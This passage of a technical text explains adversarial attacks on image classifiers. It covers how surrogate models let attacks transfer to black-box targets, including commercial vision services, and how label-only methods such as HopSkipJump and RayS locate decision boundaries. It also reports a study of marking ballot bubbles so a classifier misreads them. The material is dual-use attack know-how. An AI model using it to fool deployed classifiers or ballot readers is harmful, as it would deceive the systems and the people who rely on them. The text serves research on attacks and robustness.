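Demontis and colleagues measured the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. They trained classifiers to tell an 8 from a 9, using 5,900 images for each target and a different 5,900 for each surrogate, and trained the surrogates without querying the targets. When the two gradients were better aligned, attacks on the two models changed images in more similar ways, and the attack built on the surrogate kept more of the white-box attack's success against the target. Both correlations were statistically significant.

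The premise looks much weaker for large networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet. For each pair, the average cosine between the gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, which they describe as almost orthogonal. This is still more than chance would give, since two random directions in the 150,528 dimensions of a typical ImageNet input have a cosine of about 0.0026 in magnitude. But by the formula, an attack computed on one of these networks has only 1% to 4% of the white-box effect on another, and would need a step 25 to 100 times as long to match it.

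### What a longer step does

Liu and colleagues measured the size of a change as the root mean square over all pixel values, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They started from 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. The table shows how many were still classified correctly after each kind of change.

| Change | Typical size | Correct on the network used to make it | Correct on the other networks |
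|---|---|---|---|
| Small, found by repeated optimisation | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% | 84% to 100% |
| Large, found by repeated optimisation | 22.5 to 23.8 | 0% | 5% to 39% |
| Large, one step along the gradient | 23.5 to 23.7 | 1% to 5% | 7% to 25% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | – | 67% to 86% |

The small changes always fooled the network they were made on but hardly ever fooled another. Changes about 18 times as large usually transferred. Noise, shown in the last row, caused far fewer errors than the attacks did, though for one network it caused errors on up to a third of the images. This comparison matters because a change of 23 is easy to see, and one could suspect that any disturbance of that size would confuse a classifier.

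A factor of 18 is less than the 25 to 100 that the formula gives. But the small changes were probably not the smallest possible, and a linear approximation is unreliable over such distances, so these numbers neither confirm nor refute the formula.

Liu and colleagues attribute transfer to similarities between the networks' decision boundaries. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped how five networks classified it as they altered it along two directions, the gradient of the VGG-16 network and a random direction. The regions that the networks classified correctly had similar outlines, and all were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. So a direction can be nearly orthogonal to a network's gradient at the original image and still lead out of the correct region within a short distance. One photograph and one plane are weak evidence for a general claim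 about networks with 1,000 classes, but the result is consistent with the table.

The same map had a small hole in VGG-16's region, close to the original photograph, where VGG-16 was wrong and the other networks were right. An attacker who looks for the smallest change that fools VGG-16 can end up in such a hole. The third premise then fails completely, because the attacker has crossed a boundary that only the surrogate has. Moving further from the photograph doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues found that an image moved along a single line can become adversarial, stop being adversarial, and become adversarial again. They could make every image fool another network, ResNet-152, with a single gradient step from VGG-16, but the hardest image needed a change of nearly 81 out of 255.

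### Smooth surrogates

An attacker can avoid some of these holes by choosing a surrogate with a smoother loss. A model that fits its training data very closely has a bumpy loss, and many of the bumps depend on which examples were in the training set. An attack that climbs the surrogate's loss can stop on a bump that the target doesn't have. Demontis and colleagues measured this dependence by training the same kind of surrogate on ten different training sets and recording how much the loss at a given point varied between them. Attacks made on surrogates with more variable losses transferred worse.

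In a comparison of strongly and weakly regularised versions of each kind of model, attacks on the strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average. This was still true when the surrogates had only 20% of the training data, and error rates on the targets were similar. However, adversarial examples made with strongly regularised surrogates need larger changes.

The results also held in a very different setting, Android malware detection. There the attacker could only add features to a program, at most 30 out of 5,000, so that the malware would keep working. The one big difference was with random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. On digits, other models' adversarial examples fooled the forests easily. In one tree, a digit counted as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An l2 attack changes almost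 every pixel a little, so it crosses many such thresholds. An attack that changes only 30 features doesn't affect most of the trees, and the forests were much more robust to it.

### Accuracy as a measure of threat

In Papernot and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, adversarial examples from the surrogate with about 60% accuracy transferred as well as those from the two with about 71%. With ε = 0.3, the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the examples from each surrogate. The less accurate surrogate also needed only half as many queries, because it started from 500 seed images and the others started from 1,000. After six rounds of doubling, it had used 32,000 queries and each of the others had used 64,000.

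Surrogate C in the filter example shows how this can happen. Accuracy depends on which side of the boundary ordinary inputs fall, while whether a fixed step succeeds depends on its length and the surrogate's slope at the inputs under attack. Extra queries can improve accuracy without making the step much more likely to succeed.

In the same work on digits, Papernot and colleagues also generated the surrogate's training images with steps of 0.3 instead of 0.1, and its accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. But the share of adversarial examples that transferred fell from 22.35% to 10.82% at ε = 0.25, and only from 85.22% to 82.07% at ε = 0.5. A large enough perturbation makes up for poor alignment, so differences between surrogates show most clearly when the attacker has to keep the change small.

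Accuracy still matters. Across the nine digit surrogates discussed earlier, accuracy and transfer rose together, as one would expect, since a surrogate that has learned more of the task will often have learned more of the slope too. But an operator shouldn't be reassured to learn that somebody's copy has only 60% accuracy. Operators have the target's gradient, so they can train a surrogate and compute its alignment without running any attacks. Attackers don't have that gradient and have to try examples on the target.

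### Why a chosen error is harder to transfer

So far, any mistake by the target has counted as a success. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and such attacks transfer far less often. Liu and colleagues optimised images to make one network give a class they had picked. That network gave the chosen class every time, while the other networks gave it for 0% to 4% of the images.

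To cause any error, the attacker only has to move the image out of the region that the target classifies correctly, and there are many ways to do that. To cause a chosen error, they have to move it into one particular region out of 1,000, and the locations of those regions differ much more between models. Liu and colleagues looked at images that fooled two networks at once after a single step along VGG-16's gradient, and found that both networks gave the same wrong answer for only 13% to 35% of them. On the map around the anemone fish, no network used more than 21 of its 1,000 classes, so almost any class an attacker might pick was absent from that plane.

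Errors also tend to concentrate in a few classes. As Papernot and colleagues increased the size of the change, the digit classifier hosted by MetaMind came to label most altered digits as a 4 or an 8. At ε = 0.25, it classified 89% of the 3s as 8s. This pattern helps an attacker who wants a 3 classified as an 8 more than one who wants it classified as a 1.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

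Liu and colleagues got around part of the problem with an *ensemble*, a group of surrogates that the attacker tries to fool together. For an altered image *x*\* and a chosen class *y*\*, their method minimises

−log( α₁*p*₁ + α₂*p*₂ + … + α*ₖpₖ* )

where *pᵢ* is the probability that surrogate *i* gives to *y*\* when it sees *x*\*, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. They repeated the experiment five times, each time making images with four of the networks and testing them on the fifth.

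| | Single surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: fifth network still correct | 5% to 39% | 0% to 6% |
| Size of the change | About 23 | About 17 |
| Targeted: fifth network gives the chosen class | 0% to 4% | 11% to 46% |
| Size of the change | About 23 | About 31 |

The targeted comparison isn't quite fair because the ensemble's images had larger changes, but the extra size doesn't explain the result. When Liu and colleagues allowed changes of about 31 using a single surrogate, the other networks still gave the chosen class at most 5% of the time.

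Averaging helps because the surrogates' peculiarities partly cancel out, while whatever they share with the target adds up. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of *c*, then the sum of *k* surrogate gradients has a cosine of *c*√*k*/√(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) with the target's. For *c* = 0.02 and four surrogates, this comes to 0.039, which is nearly double but still small. After a single gradient step on the ensemble, the fifth network still classified 19% to 23% of images correctly. The near-perfect results needed 100 steps of optimisation, which can search for an image that fools all four surrogates instead of stopping at one that fools a single surrogate.

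The main drawback is the computation needed to obtain the surrogates. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, describe this computation as prohibitive for a diverse family of models, which limits the size of ensembles. An attacker who trains each surrogate on the target's outputs can reuse the same outputs for all of them, so a larger ensemble takes more computation but no more queries.

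### Tests on commercial services

In 2016 Liu and colleagues tested their adversarial images on Clarifai, a company that sold image classification. They knew nothing about its model or training data, and they sent no queries to build a surrogate. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so the researchers judged by eye whether a label was close to the target class. Of 100 targeted images made with an ensemble, 18% got a close label, compared with 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone. For a picture of rosehips altered to be classified as a stupa, a Buddhist shrine, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Many images that missed the target class still misled the service. It gave labels unrelated to the true content for 76% of the ensemble's images and 57% of VGG-16's.

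In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, a much larger study, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the vision services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. They used 180 combinations of surrogate design, training set and attack algorithm to produce 36,000 adversarial examples. Like Liu and colleagues, they trained their surrogates on public images without using the services' answers. They report that the attacks performed poorly on average, but every type had a success rate significantly above zero, and some combinations worked reliably.

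Success against such a service is hard to define. Amazon's returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol" for a handwritten zero, which are all correct, but it did not return "zero". For a picture of a baseball, it ranked "Sports" and "Sphere" above "Baseball". A researcher who looked only at the top answer would record an error before altering the image, so Mao and colleagues had to adapt the usual measures. Success rates from different studies of commercial services may not measure the same thing.

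Several laboratory findings did not hold against the four services. Earlier work had found that examples made on VGG networks transferred best, but no design stood out here. Surrogates of medium depth could also beat both shallower and deeper ones, which Mao and colleagues present as contradicting Demontis and colleagues. The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues compared versions of the same kind of model by how bumpy their losses were, and a deep network can have a smoother loss than a shallow one.

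Two of their other findings are probably related. Single-step attacks transferred better than many-step attacks, and the l2 size of a change predicted transfer much better than its l-infinity size. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full amount allowed, which gives the largest l2 distance possible under an l-infinity limit. Several of the many-step methods in the study instead search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Some of the advantage of single-step attacks may therefore come from making larger changes.

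These services have had years to change their models, and both studies predate today's multimodal systems, which take in images and text together. The success rates reported in the studies shouldn't be assumed to hold for current products.

### The objection that the models are too alike

Sceptics can point out that most reported transfer rates come from similar models. Liu and colleagues' five networks were all trained on ImageNet, and three were versions of the same design, so it isn't surprising that they make the same mistakes. A company's private model may have been trained on different data, and attacks may transfer to it less often.

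Similarity in design matters less than one would expect. Adversarial examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than those made on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which are larger versions of ResNet-50. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues tested adversarial examples across different kinds of digit classifier. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on a logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. Neural networks were the hardest to fool with examples made on other kinds of model, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. The bottom of that range may be partly due to the examples made on decision trees, which were altered only about a tenth as much as the rest.

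The models don't need to share training examples either. The same researchers split the digit images into five sets with no overlap and trained one model of each kind on each set. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. But all five sets were random samples from one collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether attacks transfer between models trained on data from different sources.

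Attacks transfer less consistently between truly different kinds of data. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trained an attack against four ImageNet networks and used it on classifiers for other image collections, changing no pixel by more than 10 out of 255. Under attack, a bird species classifier was right on 29.15% of images and an aircraft classifier on 36.87%. A house number classifier was still right on 85.85%, so the attack lowered its accuracy by at most about 14 points. ImageNet includes birds and aircraft but very little that resembles cropped photographs of digits.

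The objection is therefore right about the rates, but models with different designs and no training images in common can still share weaknesses. How many they share depends on how similar their tasks and data are, so a figure from one pair of models is a poor predictor for another. An attacker with query access can make the surrogate more like the target by training it on the target's own labels, including its mistakes, as Papernot and colleagues did.

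## Finding and following the decision boundary from labels alone

An attacker who probes the target model directly doesn't depend on how well a surrogate matches it, but learns from each label only whether the input has reached a class the attacker wants. The attacker has to use these labels to work out where the decision boundary lies, which way it faces, and how to follow it towards the original input.

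### Locating a boundary point

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines the decision boundary using a score, *S*. For an original input *x* of class *c*, let *S*(*z*) be the highest probability that the target gives to any other class at *z*, minus the probability it gives to *c*. The target misclassifies *z* when *S*(*z*) is positive. A *boundary point* is an input where *S*(*z*) = 0, so *c* ties with another class for the highest probability. With label-only access, the attacker learns only the sign of *S*(*z*), written φ(*z*), which is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. In a targeted attack, *S* is instead the probability of the class the attacker wants, minus the highest probability of any other class.

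To find a point on the boundary, the attacker needs one input on each side of it. One is the original, and the other can be any input that the target misclassifies, such as the original blended with more and more noise until its label changes. The attacker queries the midpoint of the line between the two inputs, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats.

In the earlier example, the spam filter blocks a message when 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ is greater than 10. It blocks the message at (2, 3) and delivers the one at (3, 0). The attacker tries the points 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 of the way from (2, 3) to (3, 0), and the filter blocks all three. It delivers the next two, at 0.9375 and 0.90625. After these five queries, the attacker knows that the filter's decision changes between 0.875 and 0.90625. The true value is 8/9, or about 0.889.

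Each query halves the interval, so locating the boundary to within a fraction θ of the starting distance takes log₂(1/θ) queries. For l2 attacks, Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump sets θ = *d*^(−3/2), where *d* is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so θ is about 1/170,000 and the search takes 18 queries. An ImageNet input with 150,528 values is 49 times as large, but the search takes only 26 queries. The attack uses most of its queries to find out which way the boundary faces.

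### Estimating the boundary normal

From a boundary point *z*, the attacker makes *B* small random probes. Each probe adds δ*u* to *z*, where *u* is a random direction of length 1 and δ is small. The label shows which side of the boundary the probe lands on. The attacker then averages the directions, reversing each one that led to the correct class:

*v* = (1/*B*) · Σ φ(*z* + δ*u*ᵦ) *u*ᵦ

For example, suppose the attacker is at the filter's boundary and happens to probe in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The filter blocks both probes, so the attacker reverses both and estimates the direction as (−1, −1). The true normal pointing toward the delivered side is (−0.6, −0.8), and the cosine between the two is 0.99.

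Two queries are enough here only because there are two dimensions. To see what happens with more, suppose the boundary is flat near *z* and has a normal *n* of length 1. Reversing the probes that land on the wrong side makes the component of every probe along *n* positive, and for a random direction in *d* dimensions this component averages about √(2/(π*d*)). The rest of each probe has a length of almost 1 and points in a random direction perpendicular to *n*. Adding up *B* probes therefore gives a total of about *B*√(2/(π*d*)) along the normal, but only about √*B* perpendicular to it, because the random parts mostly cancel. The cosine between the estimate and the true normal is then about

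cos θ ≈ 1/√(1 + π*d*/(2*B*))

| Queries | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Making the probes perpendicular to one another helps a little. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, prove that the average squared cosine with *B* perpendicular probes is (2(*B* − 1)/π + 1)/*d*. For 1,000 probes in 3,072 dimensions, this gives a cosine of about 0.46 instead of 0.41.

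A cosine of 0.14 means a step along the estimate goes almost entirely sideways. The step can still help because the sideways part is random and nearly perpendicular to the line back to the original input, so a short step barely lengthens that line. Halving the step halves the progress across the boundary but cuts the harm from sideways movement to a quarter. As the attacker nears the closest boundary point, it has less to gain from each step, so the estimates must improve or the steps must shrink.

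The binary search has to be so precise because the probes are short. HopSkipJump sets their length to δ = *D*/*d*, where *D* is the current distance from the original. A random probe of that length moves only about δ/√*d* along the normal to the boundary, which equals the search's tolerance, *D* · *d*^(−3/2). If the search stopped much further from the boundary, nearly all the probes would land on the same side and return the same label.

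### The HopSkipJump algorithm

HopSkipJump combines the search and the estimate. The attacker starts from a misclassified input and repeats four steps, where *t* counts the rounds.

1. Binary search along the line to the original input, stopping just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
2. Estimate the normal with 100√*t* probes. The attacker first subtracts the average label from each label, which reduces the noise when more probes land on one side than the other.
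3. Move a distance of *D*/√*t* along the estimate, away from the original class. If the target classifies the new point correctly, halve the distance until it doesn't.
4. Return to step 1 from the new point.

If the features in the filter example can also be negative, the attacker can step from the boundary point near (2.89, 0.33), which is 2.81 from the original message. A step of 2.81 along (−1, −1) leads to about (0.90, −1.65), where the filter still delivers the message. Searching from there back towards the original at (2, 3) gives a new boundary point near (1.60, 1.30), only 1.75 from the original. The minimum possible distance is 1.6, so one round has cut the excess from 1.21 to 0.15.

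On inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, HopSkipJump completes about five rounds with 1,000 queries and about 16 with 5,000. Around nine tenths of the queries are probes. The attacker can send all the probes in a round at once, which makes HopSkipJump faster than attacks that have to wait for each label before choosing the next query.

For l-infinity attacks, the attacker uses only the signs of the estimate and moves every pixel by the same amount. The attacker then moves back towards the original image by limiting how far any pixel may differ from it.

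### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of the attack that uses the true gradient of *S*, which a label-only attacker doesn't have. They also assume that there are two classes, that the gradient changes smoothly, and that it is never zero on the boundary. If the step length is *D* · *t*^(−*q*) with *q* strictly between ½ and 1, the line back to the original becomes perpendicular to the boundary, and the cosine of its angle from the perpendicular approaches 1 at least as fast as *t*^(*q*−1) approaches 0. HopSkipJump's own step of *D*/√*t* corresponds to *q* = ½, just outside the theorem's range.

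The line is perpendicular to the boundary at the nearest boundary point, but it can also be perpendicular at other points, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change.

A second theorem concerns the estimate made from labels. At an exact boundary point, the cosine between its *expected* direction and the true gradient is at least

1 − (9/8) · (*L*δ*d*/‖∇*S*‖)²

where *L* limits how fast the gradient changes from place to place and ‖∇*S*‖ is its length. Shorter probes therefore remove the bias. But the expected direction is the average over infinitely many probes, while most of the error with 100 probes is random. A third theorem shows that subtracting the average label reduces this randomness when the labels are unbalanced enough. No theorem covers the complete algorithm with a finite number of labels, so the case for it is mainly experimental.

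### Measured query costs

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack takes a random walk. It starts from a misclassified image and proposes a random step that also moves a little closer to the original. It keeps the step if the target model still misclassifies the result and discards it otherwise. A discarded step uses a query but gives the attacker no information, whereas HopSkipJump uses the labels from both successful and failed queries.

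Chen and colleagues compared the two, along with an attack called OPT, on ResNet classifiers. The table shows the median l2 distance between the adversarial examples and the originals.

| Test | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any error | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any error | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
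| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

In all three tests, HopSkipJump did slightly better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. On handwritten digits, its advantage had almost disappeared by 20,000 queries, when its median was 1.48 and the Boundary Attack's was 1.50. On ImageNet, an l2 distance of 9.75 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 6 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a distance of 0.84 is equivalent to changing every value by about 0.5.

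Chen and colleagues also report that HopSkipJump matches Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it did so with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. The ImageNet claim is weaker because it compares untargeted HopSkipJump with targeted white-box attacks, which are harder to carry out. Targeted HopSkipJump did not match them within 25,000 queries.

Gradient masking doesn't stop an attack that never uses the model's gradient. Defensive distillation, a defence against white-box attacks, trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, which makes the second network's gradients useless to some attackers. On a digit classifier with this defence, HopSkipJump succeeded 86% of the time with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000, at an l-infinity limit of 0.3. On a classifier trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on only 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries. A standard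 white-box attack succeeded on 7.4%, so the low rate reflects real robustness more than the attacker's lack of information about the model.

### What other attacks assume about the boundary

| Approach | Attacks | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Boundary Attack | Some small steps towards the original stay on the misclassified side |
| Boundary normal | HopSkipJump, Bounce, TtBA | The boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the probes |
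| Distance along a ray | OPT, Sign-OPT | The distance to the boundary changes smoothly as the ray turns |
| Sign patterns | RayS, ADBA | A good attack moves every pixel by the same amount, and neighbouring pixels often move the same way |
| Plane geometry | SurFree, Tangent Attack, CGBA | The boundary is flat or gently curved within a two-dimensional slice |

Ray attacks look for the direction *v* with the smallest *g*(*v*), the distance from the original input to the boundary in that direction. In the filter example, *g* is 2 for a ray straight down from (2, 3) and 1.6 for a ray along the normal. OPT measures how *g* changes when the ray turns slightly, and each measurement of *g* needs its own binary search.

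Sign-OPT checks only whether the boundary gets nearer, which takes one query. Suppose the ray turns from (0, −1) to about (−0.1, −0.995). The attacker queries the point at the old distance, 2, along the new ray. The filter's sum there is 9.44, so the filter delivers the message, and the boundary must be closer in the new direction. Averaging the answers over many random turns, typically 200, estimates the gradient of *g* with the same arithmetic used to estimate the normal. Xu and colleagues add momentum, so that each update also uses the direction of earlier ones. They prove a faster convergence rate, though such proofs usually require a convex objective, and the distance to a neural network's boundary may not be convex.

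RayS, an l-infinity attack, searches only directions made up of +1s and −1s. It starts with all +1s, flips the signs of large blocks of pixels, then smaller ones, and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. In the filter example, the ray (+1, +1) never reaches the boundary. Flipping the second sign gives a distance of 8, and flipping the first as well gives 8/7, the l-infinity minimum. ADBA compares two flips by testing both at the same distance, without measuring the exact distance to the boundary for either.

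Such a search needs structure because guessing whole patterns at random would take far too many tries. Only about one in 65 million random patterns of 3,072 signs has a cosine of 0.1 or more with a given direction that is spread over many pixels. The averaging method reaches a cosine of 0.1 with about 49 probes.

Geometric attacks work in a two-dimensional slice through the original input and the current boundary point, using the circle whose diameter is the line between those two points. If the boundary is straight within the slice, the point on it closest to the original lies on this circle, so CGBA searches along a semicircle for the place where the label changes. In the two-feature example, a single search finds the exact answer, (1.04, 1.72). For a real image, each slice contains only part of the boundary's normal, so the attacker has to try many slices. Even where the boundary is curved,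 every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current boundary point, so any misclassified point found there is an improvement.

### Searching in fewer dimensions

By the formula for the cosine, halving the number of dimensions is worth as much as doubling the number of probes, if the attacker loses nothing by it. They can reduce the dimensions by giving blocks of neighbouring pixels the same change or by using only smooth, low-frequency patterns. If the probes span *k* dimensions, and those contain a fraction ρ² of the normal's squared length, the cosine becomes

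ρ/√(1 + π*k*/(2*B*))

For example, treating each 4-by-4 block of an ImageNet image as one pixel leaves 9,408 values. If half of the normal's squared length lies in that smaller space, 1,000 probes give a cosine of 0.18. The attacker would need about 7,700 probes to reach the same cosine in the full space. But if the normal is no smoother than random noise, only a sixteenth of its squared length lies in the smaller space, and the gain disappears. The method works because image classifiers are often similarly sensitive to neighbouring pixels.

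Neighboring pixels do not always have similar gradients. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the 2% of gradient values with the largest magnitude and found that their signs changed at nearly every pixel in convolutional networks and about every two pixels in vision transformers. Coarse probes can find a useful direction quickly, but they can therefore miss some of the pixels that matter most. Several attacks start with large blocks and divide them later.

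### Results from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues' own attack, DPAttack, saves queries at the start by drawing a random pattern whose frequencies match those of the original image. Drawing the pattern takes no queries, and the boundary was 0.078 away along it on average, compared with 0.354 along ADBA's starting direction. DPAttack then flips groups of pixels that have the same sign in the pattern, so it searches about 6,000 to 20,000 groups instead of 150,528 values.

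The table shows the attacks' success rates against a ResNet-50 network on 200 ImageNet images, for a range of query budgets. An attack succeeded if it caused any misclassification while changing each pixel by at most 0.05.

| Attack | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| TtBA | 0.0% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100.0% |
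| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

The HopSkipJump row is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results. They also attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and their median l-infinity distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so well over half of their examples would have met the limit of 0.05. The newer attacks are probably still much better at small budgets, but the gap at 5,000 queries may be due in large part to how Liu and colleagues ran HopSkipJump.

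The improvements nearly disappear on robust models. With 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, RayS succeeded on 20.5% of images, ADBA on 20.0% and the better version of DPAttack on 22.5%. An attack with better search needs fewer queries, but it still can't find an adversarial example within a given distance if none exists there.

Attacks still need many more queries when they must reach a particular wrong class chosen in advance. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an image of the wanted class, which it rotates, crops, recolours or covers with noise. It turns the difference between the result and the image under attack into a pattern of signs, then tests the pattern with one query. Once a pattern leads to the wanted class, RayS's search refines it. The table shows success rates over 1,000 images per dataset.

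| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | CIFAR-100, 5,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Tangent Attack | 9.1% | 51.0% | 15.5% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 26.1% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 30.4% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

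The limit was 0.03 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.2 on ImageNet. A change of 0.2 is 51 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is easy to see. Even with that limit and 5,000 queries, the best attack usually failed to make the model output a chosen wrong label. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, GuidedRay succeeded 5.7% of the time, and no other attack exceeded 1.3%.

### An applied case: reading ballots

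In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tested label-only attacks on models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. US elections have not fully adopted such models, and the researchers describe their work as forward-looking. In their scenario, an attacker who controls a ballot printer adds faint marks to one candidate's empty bubble so that the model reads it as filled.

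Each image was greyscale and measured 40 by 50 pixels. For every model, the researchers attacked 250 blank and 250 filled bubbles with up to 10,000 queries per image. They limited ADBA and RayS to changes of 16/255 and SurFree to an l2 distance of 2. They then printed the altered bubbles, scanned them, and removed scanning noise with another network. The table shows how often four of the eight models still classified the bubbles correctly, first on the digital images and then on the printed ones.

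| Model | ADBA | RayS | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27.0%, 100% | 41.6%, 100% | 50.0%, 100% |
| VGG-16 | 49.8%, 100% | 92.4%, 100% | 50.0%, 100% |
| CaiT, a vision transformer | 49.4%, 68.6% | 49.8%, 66.6% | 100%, 100% |
| Linear support vector machine | 50.0%, 71.4% | 50.0%, 72.8% | 96.6%, 100% |

The many values close to 50% probably mean that an attack changed the classifier's label for every bubble of one kind and none of the other. ADBA, for instance, left the support vector machine's accuracy at exactly 50.0% whether it could change pixels by 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Only errors on blank bubbles would add votes in this scenario, so an average accuracy of 50% could mean that the attack always adds votes or that it never does.

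Printing and scanning undid most of the attacks. Afterward, ADBA still affected only two of the eight models, and SurFree affected none. This is probably because attacks that follow the boundary, or stop at their first success, end just past it, so a slight blur or shift can move the image back across. Biggio and Roli's advice to use the whole permitted distance fits this result. In earlier work on the same kind of transformer, printing weakened a white-box attack that maximizes the model's confidence in its error by only four percentage points.

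### Strongly curved boundaries

Curvature has little effect on the estimate of the normal because the probes are so short. Suppose the boundary curves equally in all directions, like a sphere of radius *R*. At a distance δ from the boundary point, the boundary has bent away from the flat approximation by about δ²/(2*R*). This spoils the estimate only if it exceeds the distance that a probe typically moves along the normal, δ/√*d*. With HopSkipJump's choice of δ, *R* would have to be less than *D*/(2√*d*), where *D* is the distance to the original image. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is under 1% of *D*.

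Chen and colleagues' theorem is much more conservative. With the same δ, its lower bound on the cosine falls below zero, and so guarantees nothing, once *L* · *D* is greater than about 0.94‖∇*S*‖. The estimate can still work well far outside the conditions under which the theorem guarantees it will.

The step that follows is more vulnerable to curvature. In the first round, it is *d* times as long as a probe, and the normal at one point is a poor guide to a curved boundary that far away. Halving the step until the target model misclassifies the result gives another adversarial point, but that point may not lead closer to the original image. The attacker may need more rounds, and can end up at a point where every small move along the boundary increases the distance to the original, even though a much closer adversarial point exists elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suspect that this happens to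 targeted attacks that start from an arbitrary image of the desired class.

### Regions that a search can miss

Binary search finds a boundary point, but not always the nearest one on the line. Suppose the target misclassifies inputs between 0.1 and 0.2 of the way from the original input to the starting point, and again from 0.7 onwards. The search tries 0.5, gets the correct label, and discards everything closer to the original. It ends at 0.7 and misses the boundary at 0.1. The earlier transfer experiments on ImageNet showed that real networks have such gaps.

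Following the boundary from 0.7 may not help either, because the two misclassified regions may not connect. Ray methods have a related problem when a small turn makes the ray miss a region, because *g* then jumps to the distance of the next region, or to infinity if there is none, and its gradient is useless.

When an attacker wants the model to output a chosen class, it is often hard to find a ray that passes through that class. Yuan and colleagues took sign patterns from images of unrelated classes and tested 200 distances along each. On CIFAR-10, 21.48% of the rays passed through the wanted class, but on ImageNet only 0.52% did. Patterns from images of the wanted class raised these figures to 38.66% and 10.12%. Starting from 30 such images instead of one raised GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet from 40.2% to 77.4% with the same 5,000 queries, so trying several starting points can help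 far more than carefully refining one.

Even an untargeted attack can fail to find a misclassified image to start from. SurFree normally adds random noise until the label changes, but this consistently failed on the ballot images, so Acharya and colleagues replaced it with a search over blocks of pixels that could take up to 1,000 queries.

### Rounded pixels and text

These attacks treat inputs as continuous, but ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels. When a CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of 10 from the original, HopSkipJump's probes change a typical value by about 0.00006. One level is 0.0039, so if the image is already stored this way, every probe around it rounds back to the same image. An attacker who can only submit such files needs much longer probes, which makes the boundary's curvature matter more. Query counts from experiments on unrounded images may underestimate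 the queries needed against a real service.

Text has no midpoints, but an attacker can still search between two messages by ordering the changes that turn one into the other. If 64 word changes turn a blocked message into a delivered one, a binary search needs six queries to find two versions that differ by a single change and get different labels. Lowd and Meek's method for spam filters also works with whole changes, starting from a message that the filter delivers and undoing or swapping changes as long as the filter keeps delivering it.

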